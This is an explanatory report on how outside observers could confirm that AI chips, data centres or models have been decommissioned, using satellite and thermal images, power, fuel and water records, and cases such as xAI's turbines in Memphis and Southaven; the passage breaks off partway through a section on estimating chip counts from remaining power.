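# Confirming from outside that AI chips, data centres or models have been decommissioned

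## What is being claimed, and what an outsider would have to show

Decommissioning an AI chip, computing cluster or trained model means ending its use with the stated intention that nobody will use it again. Checking this from outside is a form of verification, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another.

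Suppose a company announces that it has closed a cluster of 10,000 AI chips and deleted the model it trained there, but lets nobody in to check. An outsider can look at the building from above, find out how much electricity still reaches it, follow the chips through trade and resale records, or try to query the model over the internet. Each method gives evidence about a different part of the announcement. The company might also be using "closed" for working chips that are switched off but still in the building, or "deleted" for a model that is gone from its website but survives on a backup disk.

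AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Their computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. A cluster is many AI chips networked so that they can work on one task. Training produces a set of weights, which CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes as billions of numerical parameters that hold a model's knowledge. The owner stores them as files. Chips are physical, so an observer can in principle detect and count them, but the Scientific Advisory Board points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy. Weights are also easy to copy, and making an exact copy leaves no trace in the original.

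### Five claims of rising strength

"Closed" and "deleted" can stand for any of the claims below, each stronger than the one above it.

| Claim | Chips and clusters | Models | Can the owner reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | The chips draw no power | No chip is running the model | Yes, by restoring power or reloading the files |
| Disconnected | The owner has cut the links between the chips, or the site's links to the grid and the internet | The weights sit on storage that no running system can reach | Yes, with more work |
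| Removed | The chips have left the site | The weights are gone from the named machines, though a backup may survive | Yes, by installing the chips elsewhere or restoring the backup |
| Destroyed | The chips are beyond repair | The owner has overwritten the named copies | No, for those chips and those copies |
| No copy or replacement left | The owner has no equivalent chips anywhere, owned or rented | Nobody holds a copy | Only by buying new chips or training the model again |

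Some of the claims fit one kind of object better than another. "Disconnected" matters most for a cluster, because chips form a cluster only when they are networked. A cluster can also cease to exist with every chip intact, if the owner sells the hardware in lots to different buyers who put it back into use. For a model, "removed" and "destroyed" describe particular copies, and only the last claim concerns the model as such. If the developer has published the weights, that last claim cannot be established, since anyone may have taken a copy and can run it on their own machines.

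Readers often take a stronger claim from news reports than the reports support. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Microsoft had been turning off AI computing capacity that it rented from Oracle. The Indian Express' *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity* adds Oracle's reply that demand remained strong, even for older chips. Exame's *Microsoft encerra gradualmente acordo de nuvem para IA com Oracle* (2026) reports that Oracle had told investors in September that customers were paying 20% more for chip capacity whose contracts had come up for renewal that quarter, and that most of those chips were at least four years old. Microsoft's decision is therefore weak evidence that any chip has stopped for good, since another customer may have started using the same chips.

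Whether a building is still standing does not show whether its chips are still running. Texas Public Radio's *Who will clean up when AI data centers become obsolete?* (2026) describes a five-storey computing facility in Hartford, Connecticut, which closed in 2008 and stood vacant for 18 years, until demolition began in October 2026. An owner can also demolish an empty building while the chips it once held run somewhere else.

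A pause satisfies none of the five claims, because the owner intends to resume. OpenAI, for example, told the Associated Press that it would restart training of its most advanced models once it had further safeguards (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Decommissioning depends partly on the owner's intention, which no outsider can observe, but an outsider can record what the owner promised and then watch what the owner does.

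### Who is looking, and with what

An outside observer is anyone who judges the claim without inspection rights, which are legal or agreed powers to enter the site, examine equipment or demand records. Outside observers differ greatly in what they can find out. A foreign state has its own satellites and other tools for watching another state from outside, known as national technical means, and may also hold customs files, bank reports and intelligence about the other country's power grid.

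Campaign groups and independent researchers lack the secret sources, but they can buy satellite images and read permits and company documents. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the Open Nuclear Network, a non-state group that used commercial images to reveal maintenance and possible expansion at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. The most extensive public work on AI chips comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities that house only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a wider search might locate more, but the results show that identifying a chip's owner is not enough to establish where the chip is.

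Journalists rely mainly on human sources, as in the Microsoft case, and their readers often cannot tell how much an unnamed source was in a position to see. Customers have the narrowest view, but for a model it is also the most direct, because they can send the service a prompt and see what comes back.

Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods for detecting violations of an AI agreement by what each requires from others. Access-dependent methods need the consent of the country under suspicion, and consist of inspections at data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Hardware-dependent methods need rules that bind chip makers, who would build location tracking or automatic reporting into their products. A state that has neither consent nor such chips can still use the remaining five, which Wasil and colleagues group under national technical means:

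- remote sensing, which looks for the visible and thermal signs of a data centre from satellites or aircraft;
- whistleblowers, who report from inside or from the neighbourhood;
- energy monitoring, which looks for the power consumption of large groups of chips;
- customs data analysis, which follows hardware across borders;
- financial intelligence, which follows large payments for it.

The list of five methods is written for governments. States hold customs files and bank reports, and one form of energy monitoring that Wasil and colleagues describe relies on grid data obtained by espionage. A campaign group would have only purchased images, willing insiders and whatever trade and power figures are public. Whistleblowing counts as a no-access method only for the observer, since the source needs plenty of access.

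All ten methods are also designed to catch activity that an agreement forbids, whereas someone checking a shutdown wants to confirm that activity has stopped. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that national technical means are poor at identifying software-level violations and at defeating a concerted attempt to hide, and deleting a model happens entirely in software. They leave the detection of unauthorised deployment to later work, so their ten methods do not include querying a public AI service. Such queries may be the only way for a member of the public to test whether a model has been withdrawn.

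*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that many of the ideal technical tools for verification do not exist yet, and that greater access, such as physical inspection, can often substitute for them. Outside observers cannot use this substitute because they lack that access.

### The declared item and everything else

Finding out whether the company has told the truth takes two tests. A declared-item check tests whether the named chip, cluster or model has been decommissioned. A completeness check tests whether any undeclared chip, cluster or copy remains. In the opening example, the declared items are one building at a known address and one model with a known name. An observer knows where to look, may have records of the site from when it was busy, and can return next month. For the completeness check, the observer has no address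 to start from and no clear point at which to stop.

The first four claims in the table call only for a declared-item check, while the fifth is about the rest of the world. Which claim matters depends on who is asking. A town that objected to cooling-fan noise needs to know only that this site is quiet. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have to ensure either that AI chips do not exist or that nobody uses them for forbidden development, so a government under an arrangement like it needs to know about undeclared chips.

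Koopmanschap and Barten also distinguish monitoring known chips from detecting hidden capacity. They conclude that detection is the task most likely to become intractable as the computing power needed for a violation falls, and that if detection fails, a control regime can monitor only what its members choose to show. Faced with the same difficulty, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips and their supply chain to searching for secret data centres, partly because advances in distributed training will let many separate sites work as one.

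Passing the declared-item check can make the completeness check harder. If a company truthfully reports removing 10,000 working chips from a known building, it passes the first check, but there are now 10,000 more chips to account for in the second.

### What a sign of activity is worth, and what silence is worth

Scher and Thiergart describe verification as giving one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. A single good observation of activity can refute a claim of shutdown, but observing none only makes the claim more probable.

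Electricity use is one example. In synchronous training, all the chips in a cluster alternate between heavy computation and exchanging results about once a second, and the whole site's power draw rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) concludes that a passive meter outside the operator's control can detect this rhythm. If a meter on the cluster's supply records the rhythm after the announced closing date, the claim that the cluster is off is false, whatever the evidence from other sites. If the meter records no rhythm, the chips may be off, but they may also be answering users' questions instead of training, standing idle between jobs, or running in another building.

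A sign is strong evidence only if it is unlikely to have another cause. A warm roof or a full car park at a closed data centre may mean that the cluster is running, or that a crew is dismantling it.

The likelihood ratio puts a number on the difference. It states how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

*likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false*

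An observer starts with prior odds, the odds on the claim before the evidence arrives, and updates them by a simple rule:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

Suppose an observer's prior odds that the cluster is closed are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the meter would show the training rhythm on half of all days if the company were still using the cluster, and on one day in a thousand, through some error, if the cluster were closed.

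- The rhythm appears. The likelihood ratio is 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, and the odds fall from 3 to 0.006. The probability that the cluster is closed drops from 75% to about 0.6%.
- No rhythm appears. The likelihood ratio is 0.999 ÷ 0.5, or almost exactly 2, and the odds rise from 3 to 6. The probability climbs from 75% to about 86%.

The same test can therefore nearly refute the claim if it detects activity, or slightly support it if it finds nothing. If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, and *d* is the chance that the test would have caught a cluster still in use, then finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ (1 − *d*) in favour of the claim. A test that catches activity half the time gives a ratio of 2, and one that catches it 99 times in 100 gives a ratio of 100. A test that could never have caught it gives a ratio of 1, so finding nothing is no evidence. An observer has to estimate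 how likely the test was to detect a cluster still in use before giving any weight to an absence of signs.

Repeating a weak test adds little evidence if it fails for the same reason each time. Ten silent days would multiply the odds by about a thousand only if each day gave an independent chance of detection. If the company has switched the cluster from training to answering users, every reading will lack the training rhythm for that reason, and the tenth adds almost nothing to the first. Methods that fail for different reasons add more, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect a combination of independent methods to raise the chance of detection.

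The rule applies to the announcement too. If a company would issue the same press release whether or not it had closed the cluster, the release has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence of closure. The ratio rises if a false statement would harm the company. The Scientific Advisory Board similarly writes that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

### From chips to megawatts

For most physical methods, the chance of detection depends heavily on size, which is most conveniently measured by electrical power. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts (MW) continuously, or roughly one kilowatt each. At that rate, 1,000 draw about 1 MW, and 100 draw about 100 kilowatts and fit in a 12-metre container. The power needed per H100-equivalent falls as hardware improves, because newer chips do more computing per watt, so a 10 MW site full of them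 can hold well over 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellite surveillance reliably detects facilities above 10 MW if nobody is deliberately hiding them, but that it might fail below that level. They caution that this threshold rests on a single open analysis. The cluster in the opening example is right at the threshold. If the company had kept a tenth of its chips and moved them, the new site would draw about 1 MW and could use the kind of cooling equipment also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

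## What satellite and aerial images show of a closed data centre

When the owner has named the site, an observer can compare images from before and after the closing date. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its map of known sites covers about 46% of the world's AI computing power as of 3 December 2026, though the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten had earlier reported 15%.

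### What an image can resolve

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight and produce images that look like photographs taken from directly above. An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites supply free images at 10 metres, enough to follow land clearing and the construction of large buildings. Commercial suppliers such as Airbus and Vantor sell much sharper images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, concludes that a trained analyst can identify the main outdoor equipment at 50 centimetres or better. The analyst generally needs better than 30 centimetres to make out the small fans on a chiller.

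| Feature | Appearance from above | What its removal would show |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall, which holds the chips | A large building with a flat, pale roof | The hall has gone, but the chips may have left intact beforehand |
| Substation, which brings in grid power | An open concrete yard with transformers and steel frames | The site has lost that grid connection, though it may have another |
| Gas turbines, which generate power on site | Large units in neat rows with round exhaust stacks | The site has lost one source of power |
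| Backup generators, usually diesel | Smaller boxes in rows beside the hall, without fans | Very little, since they run only when the main supply fails |
| Cooling towers, which release heat to the air | Rectangular blocks with a few large round fans | The site can no longer shed the heat that those towers carried off |
| Air-cooled chillers, which draw heat out of the hall | Container-like boxes with many small fans in a grid | The same, for the heat that those chillers handled |

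Many data centres lack some of these features. In hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, builders may put the substation indoors. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors too, and some sites get their power from a plant many kilometres away. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. A substation beside a hall may also serve an unrelated factory. An observer therefore needs images from when the site was busy to establish which equipment it had and depended on.

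Images taken during construction, before the roof goes on, can show part of the interior. The foundations may show where the rows of racks will stand, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests using them to estimate how much equipment the hall can hold. Once the roof is on, optical images can't show the racks or chips. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers whom the study cites, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because it is so hard to work out the number of chips, their type and their power consumption from them. The study accepts that optical images can't show the chips, but defends using them to check visible equipment and roughly estimate a site's capacity.

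### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI starts its capacity estimates with the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat, which the building has to remove, so the size of the cooling plant indicates how much power the chips could draw.

An analyst identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and the fans on each, and measures the diameter of the fans and the floor area of the unit. A statistical model, which Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these measurements into the heat that one unit can remove, in megawatts. Two formulas do the rest:

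*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

*total facility power = IT power × peak PUE*

IT power is the power that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the whole facility's power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless it has evidence otherwise.

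Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The model estimated their combined capacity at 210.5 MW of heat. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW using standard industry factors.

Product specifications suggest that a data centre's real cooling capacity could be between half and twice the estimate from Epoch AI's model, because the heat that a cooling unit removes depends on how the operator runs it. Fan speed makes a large difference, and a still image does not show it. Epoch AI has seen smaller errors in practice. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, and elsewhere they fell between 77% and 118% of a reference value. However, Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those reference values, so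 the errors at a new site may be larger.

Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause a bigger error than fan speed can. Epoch AI estimated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it had applied its cooling-tower model to units that turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

The method estimates the most power a site could be using, but not how much it is using, because a cooling tower looks much the same from above whether or not it is in use. The estimate for the Omaha building would still be 210 MW if every chip in it were switched off.

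The ceiling falls only when the owner removes cooling equipment, and even then it may not fall far enough. Suppose Google removed six of the seven towers in Omaha. The last would still have a capacity of about 30 MW, or from 15 to 60 MW if the model is wrong by a factor of two. The 10,000-chip cluster in the opening example draws about 10 MW, so the remaining tower could cool all of it. To rule out a cluster of that size, an observer would have to see that nearly all the cooling equipment was gone and know that the site had no other cooling indoors.

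### A stripped site and an idle one

The Federation of American Scientists found that optical images are better for tracking a data centre's construction than its continuing operation. This is partly because suppliers make old images easier to get than new ones, and a recent high-resolution image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars. A finished data centre also changes little on the outside, and vehicles coming and going show only that staff are probably there.

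Switching off a data centre is therefore almost invisible in optical images. Dismantling one is much easier to see, because large objects disappear over weeks or months.

The most telling sign of a stripped site is the loss of its cooling plant, because a hall cannot run tens of megawatts of chips for long without a way to remove the heat. A dismantled substation is also good evidence, provided that the site has no second power connection and no generators of its own. If both the cooling plant and the substation are gone, the hall cannot run a large cluster until someone rebuilds them, and the rebuilding would also be visible.

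The main alternative explanation for missing equipment is an upgrade. New generations of chips may need different cooling and more power, so an owner may remove the old equipment to replace it. Early images of a closure and an upgrade would look alike, so the observer has to keep buying images to see whether new equipment is installed on the empty concrete.

Other changes are weaker evidence:

- An empty car park fits a closed site, but also a working one on a public holiday.
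- Lorries at the loading bay may be collecting chips or delivering them.
- Missing backup generators leave the site less reliable, but it can still run on its main supply.
- An untouched roof shows nothing, because workers can carry every chip out through the door.

Images cannot directly confirm that chips have been removed or destroyed. At best, they show that a hall no longer has the cooling or power equipment to run them. If all that equipment is still in place, the image is about equally likely whether the cluster is running or idle, so it does little to show which.

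A promise to stop building is easier to check. Epoch AI could see from images of Fairwater that Microsoft had paused construction of the site's second phase in January 2025.

### An announcement that the images contradicted

The clearest example of images contradicting a company's statements comes from construction. In October 2024 Khazna Data Centers, a large builder of data centres in the Middle East, announced a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with 20 halls of 5 MW each and a footprint of 100,000 square metres. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's statements with free images from Sentinel-2 and Google Earth.

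Khazna said on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth, which was enough to confirm the statement even at 10 metres per pixel.

On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and bare ground across the eastern part of the site, and images from 28 May and 10 June still show foundation work. In August the metal frame was nearing completion, but part of the eastern end still had none.

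The opening date also slipped. Khazna had first said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but its April statement gave December 2026 for completing an initial phase. Ground images would have led an observer to doubt the original date months before it passed.

By "steel structures", Khazna may have meant something narrower than the frame of the whole building. Closure announcements can be just as vague. If a company says only that it has "retired" a site, nobody can use an image to disprove it, but anyone who can afford an image from 2 June can check a promise to remove all the cooling towers by 1 June.

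### What heat adds

Thermal infrared images can reveal activity that optical images miss. Every surface gives off more infrared radiation as it warms. A sensor measures this radiation from above, and analysts correct for the atmosphere and convert the result into a surface temperature. *Wildfire Propagation Modeling* explains this process for satellites used to detect fires.

 

A thermal image shows the temperature of outer surfaces, such as a roof, a transformer or the top of a chiller. Scott Herman, chief technical officer of the British satellite company SatVu, told The National in *Oil pipeline damage to be tracked by heat-sensing satellites* (2026) that the company's images are detailed enough to see inside pipes and buildings, but strictly, they register heat from inside a building only once it has reached the outside.

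The resolution of thermal images varies far more than that of optical images. MODIS, an instrument on NASA's Terra satellite, has pixels 1 kilometre across, according to *Wildfire Propagation Modeling using Satellite-Derived Parameters and Generalized Elliptical Frames* (2025). Each pixel covers ten times the footprint of the Ajman data centre. SatVu's *High resolution thermal data from space* gives a resolution of around 100 metres for thermal images from the American Landsat satellites, or about 10 pixels for Ajman. Hydrosat (2026), another commercial supplier, advertises 30-metre pixels with a temperature error below 2 °C, which would give about 110 pixels. SatVu's HotSat-2, launched on 30 March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, or some 8,000 pixels for the same building. Of these, only HotSat-2 could distinguish one row of chillers from the next.

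The wavelength matters too. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that HotSat-2 works in the mid-wave infrared, at about 3.7 to 5 micrometres, and not in the long-wave band. A surface radiates most strongly at a wavelength that shortens as it gets hotter:

*peak wavelength in micrometres = 2,898 ÷ temperature in kelvin*

A turbine stack at 700 kelvin (427 °C) emits most strongly near 4.1 micrometres, which is inside HotSat-2's band, while emission from a roof at 300 kelvin (27 °C) peaks near 9.7 micrometres, well outside it. Hot exhaust therefore stands out, but a roof a few degrees warmer than its neighbours gives a fainter signal.

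Sunlight, weather and season can hide that fainter signal. Commenting on SatVu's first satellite in BBC News' *HotSat-1*, remote-sensing scientist Simon Proud warned that accuracy needs checking, especially by day, when the sensor picks up sunlight as well as the actual temperature. He also stressed that measurements need to be stable over time. Thick cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light. An idle roof in July sunshine can be hotter than the roof of a working hall in January, and cooling plant works harder in hot weather. The fairest comparison uses clear nights in the same season, before and after the closing date, with a nearby building as a control.

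It is still uncertain whether such a comparison can distinguish a running hall from an idle one. SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas, and said the warm chillers and transformers made clear which parts were active and which were dormant. The site is a favourable case because it consumes 700 MW, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. SatVu's release includes no operating records to check the claim against.

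SatVu also described the image as showing activity in near real time, but it released the image in December 2025. HotSat-1 worked only between June and December 2023, according to the European Space Agency's page *About HotSat-1*, and HotSat-2 had not yet launched. If the image came from SatVu's own satellite, it was about two years old when released.

An analyst could probably use thermal images taken on a clear night to distinguish a fully loaded 100 MW hall from a cold one. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a data centre has started operating. The Federation of American Scientists expects heat from roofs, chillers and substations to be visible at HotSat-2's resolution, but leaves testing this to future research. The closure of a 10 MW cluster on a 300 MW site shared with other customers would be much harder to detect, because it would change the site's total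 heat by only about 3%.

A thermal image also records only a single moment, so a hall that appears cold may have been running the day before. A warm hall may contain ordinary servers rather than AI chips.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The best-documented use of optical and thermal images together involves power equipment at the data centres of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. SpaceX bought xAI in 2026 and now runs it as SpaceXAI. In June 2024, xAI announced a large computing site in Memphis, Tennessee, later called Colossus 1, and began installing gas turbines there.

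Sources differ on the timing of the turbine permits. The Federation of American Scientists says permits for 15 temporary turbines were offered in 2024. *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that campaigned against the turbines, says a records request in August 2024 turned up no permits. According to the timeline, xAI applied for permits for 15 turbines in January 2025, and the county health department approved them on 2 July 2025.

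Meanwhile, the group had commissioned a flight over the site. The photographs, which it released on 9 April 2025, showed 35 turbines. The mayor of Memphis replied that only 15 of them were running. Ordinary photographs could not show how many were running, so the group arranged another flight with a handheld thermal camera, and on 24 April the images showed more than 30 turbines in operation.

In June the group gave notice that it intended to sue, and the group says xAI then removed all the turbines that lacked permits. A satellite image from 19 October 2025 shows 12 turbines, fewer than the 15 that the permit allows. An outsider had shown, without entering the site, that the turbines were there, that most were running, and later that most were gone.

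Turbines are unusually easy to check in satellite and aerial images. Unlike chips, they stand outdoors, an analyst can count them, and their exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the air.

Even for turbines, the removal showed only that they had left Memphis. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* cites a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center who said that the temporary turbines disappeared from Colossus 1 around the time that similar ones began to appear in Southaven, Mississippi. The Southaven turbines supply Colossus 2, a newer data centre just across the state line. Images can show that two machines look alike, but they usually can't show that they are the same machine.

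In late January 2026 the non-profit newsroom Floodlight flew a thermal drone beside the Southaven plant. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 of the 27 turbines were running. Public records showed that 18 had run at some point since November, so a turbine that was cold during the flight had not necessarily been retired.

The drone flight took months to prepare. Reporter Evan Simon told Gillies in *Inside the reporting* that he had to get a drone licence, find a legal take-off point in a neighbour's garden and wait out a winter storm that delayed him by nearly a week. He then asked three experts to check the images before publishing a count.

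Mississippi's environmental regulator counted 46 turbines at Southaven in May 2026, 60 in June and 69 in July. On 30 July it signed an agreement with an xAI affiliate to have all 69 removed. Campbell (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* that the work would take a year. Thirteen turbines that were close to the state's 12-month limit for portable equipment may run until the end of 2026, and the newest may stay until July 2027.

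A lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, could change that timetable. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on 30 October 2026, but had not yet ruled on a request to halt the turbines while the case proceeds.

If the company keeps to the agreement, images from August 2027 should show that all 69 temporary turbines are gone. The images should also show permanent turbines in their place, because xAI has a permit for 41 at the same site, with a combined capacity of about 1,200 MW. At least 27 of these were under construction by July 2026. An observer who counted only the temporary turbines would wrongly conclude that the power plant had shut down completely.

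The turbines are even weaker evidence about the chips. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI inferred in 2025 that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were operating at Colossus 2, partly from turbines that looked connected and partly from Musk's own posts. Removal of the turbines would not show that the chips had stopped operating, since the data centre may have found another source of power.

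While the temporary turbines were leaving Memphis, the local utility was already supplying Colossus 1 with 150 MW from the grid and expected to add another 150 MW that autumn. In May 2026, almost a year after the removals, the company agreed to give the AI developer Anthropic access to 300 MW of computing capacity at Colossus 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026).

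## What electricity, fuel and water records show

Chips need electricity to compute, so figures for the power reaching a site can show whether equipment still there is in use. They also give an upper limit on how much computation the site could have done. But the owner, the utility or a regulator holds most of these figures, and outsiders get them late, without much detail or not at all.

### The load before and after a shutdown

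AI chips are expensive, so owners try to keep them busy day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a data centre's load as high, continuous and flat, whereas most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and cold stores also have flat loads, which makes a hidden cluster harder to find. But at a declared site, the observer already knows the customer and only has to see the load fall.

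A site's electricity use rarely falls to zero after its chips are decommissioned. Lighting, alarms and some ventilation stay on, and another tenant may share the building and its meter. Chips that are switched on but idle also draw power. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 63 and 96 watts from an idle A100, an older Nvidia AI chip, depending mainly on how recently it had been working. A fully busy A100 draws about 370 watts, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by the same researchers, so an idle one uses roughly a sixth to a quarter of its working power. If other chips behave similarly, a site whose load has fallen by 98% has probably cut the power to most of its chips, because idling alone would not reduce the load that much.

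### Which records exist and who holds them

| Record | What it shows | How often it appears | Who has to release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills and meter data | Energy used and, for large customers, usually the peak load | Monthly for bills, often every 15 to 60 minutes for meters | The utility or the owner |
| Filings with grid operators and regulators | The load of a site, or a total for many sites | Usually once a year, or when a project applies to connect | The regulator, which may keep single sites confidential |
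| Air permits | Which generators the owner may run, and within what limits | When the regulator issues or changes one | Usually nobody, since most are public |
| Fuel deliveries | Roughly how much power the site generates for itself | With each delivery, or continuously for piped gas | The supplier or the owner, though anyone can watch lorries arrive |
| Water accounts | Roughly how much heat the site removes by evaporation | Monthly or quarterly | The water utility, which is often a public body |

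Bills are the most useful of these records. A bill for 1,440 megawatt-hours over 30 days means an average load of 2 megawatts, and the peak figure shows whether the load was ever much higher. But Koopmanschap and Barten note that monitoring power consumption requires the utility's cooperation, which a foreign state or a campaign group may not get.

Air permits are easier to obtain, but they show only what the owner is allowed to run. Fuel records help if the site generates its own electricity, because the utility's meter does not register it. A diesel generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, so a steady 2 MW would use about 12,000 litres a day, or one large tanker every two or three days. An observer on a public road could count the tankers, but could not see gas arriving by pipeline.

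Water records provide a separate check on sites with evaporative cooling. Evaporating a litre of water carries off about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat. A site that sheds 100 MW of heat entirely this way uses about 3.5 million litres a day, and at 2 MW it would use about 70,000. If electricity use falls by 98% and water use hardly changes, one of the two figures needs explaining. Many data centres evaporate little or no water, though, so low water use at such a site isn't evidence that it has shut down.

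### What the United States collects

The United States has no complete public record of what individual data centres consume. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA 2026), the federal energy statistics agency, announced three voluntary pilot studies covering 196 companies in Texas, Washington State and the Washington, DC, area. Senator Warren's office (2026) objected that the pilots covered only a fraction of the country's data centres and that each company had to report on only one site. The agency had reason to be cautious, because its 2024 survey of cryptocurrency mines stopped after two mining companies sued, claiming that it was rushed and invasive (Kearney, Reuters).

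On 27 November 2026 the EIA proposed a broader annual survey of data centres of 1 MW or more. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) puts the number of filers at 1,400. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the survey would start in 2027 and the threshold refers to a site's design capacity. A data centre designed for 100 MW would therefore still have to report if its use fell to 2 MW. The same article describes a new federal requirement for utilities to list customers that use 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. A site whose use fell to 2 MW might drop off that register, and its absence would not show whether it was still using 2 MW or had stopped using power.

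Annual figures also don't reliably show when a site closed. If a site's load fell from 100 MW to 2 MW on 1 July, its average for the year would be about 51 MW, almost the same as if it had run at 50 MW all year.

Even when a regulator collects good figures, outsiders may not see them. In September 2026 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, sent a survey of more than 250 questions to over 400 data-centre projects. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) reports that the questions cover on-site power, water use and cooling, and that respondents must attest that their answers are accurate. Developers had failed to answer earlier state surveys about water. This time 95% of the projects responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*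 (2026), but ERCOT had promised to keep individual answers confidential.

ERCOT later asked the developers for permission to publish their energy and water use site by site. By 3 December the developers of only six projects had said they were willing. ERCOT thought some developers feared revealing their exact locations, and offered to publish the county instead of the coordinates. The state will not list the projects that decline, so an outsider who cannot find a site in the published data won't know whether its owner refused or ERCOT never asked.

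A bill before Congress would go further by requiring annual public reports on the environmental impact of every AI data centre above 50 MW, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The bill exempts confidential commercial information, and an owner might argue that detailed power figures are exempt.

### A fall in load without a shutdown

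A steep fall in a site's grid use may reflect a change of power source rather than a shutdown. In July 2026 a power line failed in Ashburn, Virginia, and nearby data centres switched to their backup generators. ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* reports that more than 3 gigawatts of load left the grid within seconds, about 3% of the regional total at the time. Nobody disclosed which sites had switched. In a similar event two years earlier, 60 data centres with a combined load of 1.5 gigawatts left the grid for several hours, and all 60 might have appeared to shut down if judged only by the grid operator's figures.

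Some owners also cut their consumption on request (demand response). Geman's *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI has pledged to do so during grid emergencies at the US campuses it develops itself. OpenAI's agreement for a planned 3.2-gigawatt campus in Georgia includes 1 gigawatt of flexible demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand*. The article adds that modern systems can reduce a data centre's load in under a minute. In a survey cited in CNA's *Data centers' 'flexible' power usage could save the grid billions*, data centres said they could cut peak power by 10% to 30%, with some of the largest able to cut more.

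The size and length of the drop help to distinguish these cases from a closure. Demand response normally lasts for hours and leaves most of the load in place. A 98% drop that lasts three months needs another explanation, most likely a closure or a new source of power. To rule out a new source, the observer has to check permits, fuel and the generators themselves. The utility's figures may cover only part of a site's supply, as with Colossus 1 in the previous section, which ran partly on gas turbines and partly on the grid.

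### How many chips the remaining power could run

If an observer knows all the power still reaching a site, simple division limits the number of chips that could be working there:

*chips still running ≤ remaining power ÷ (power per chip × cooling overhead)*

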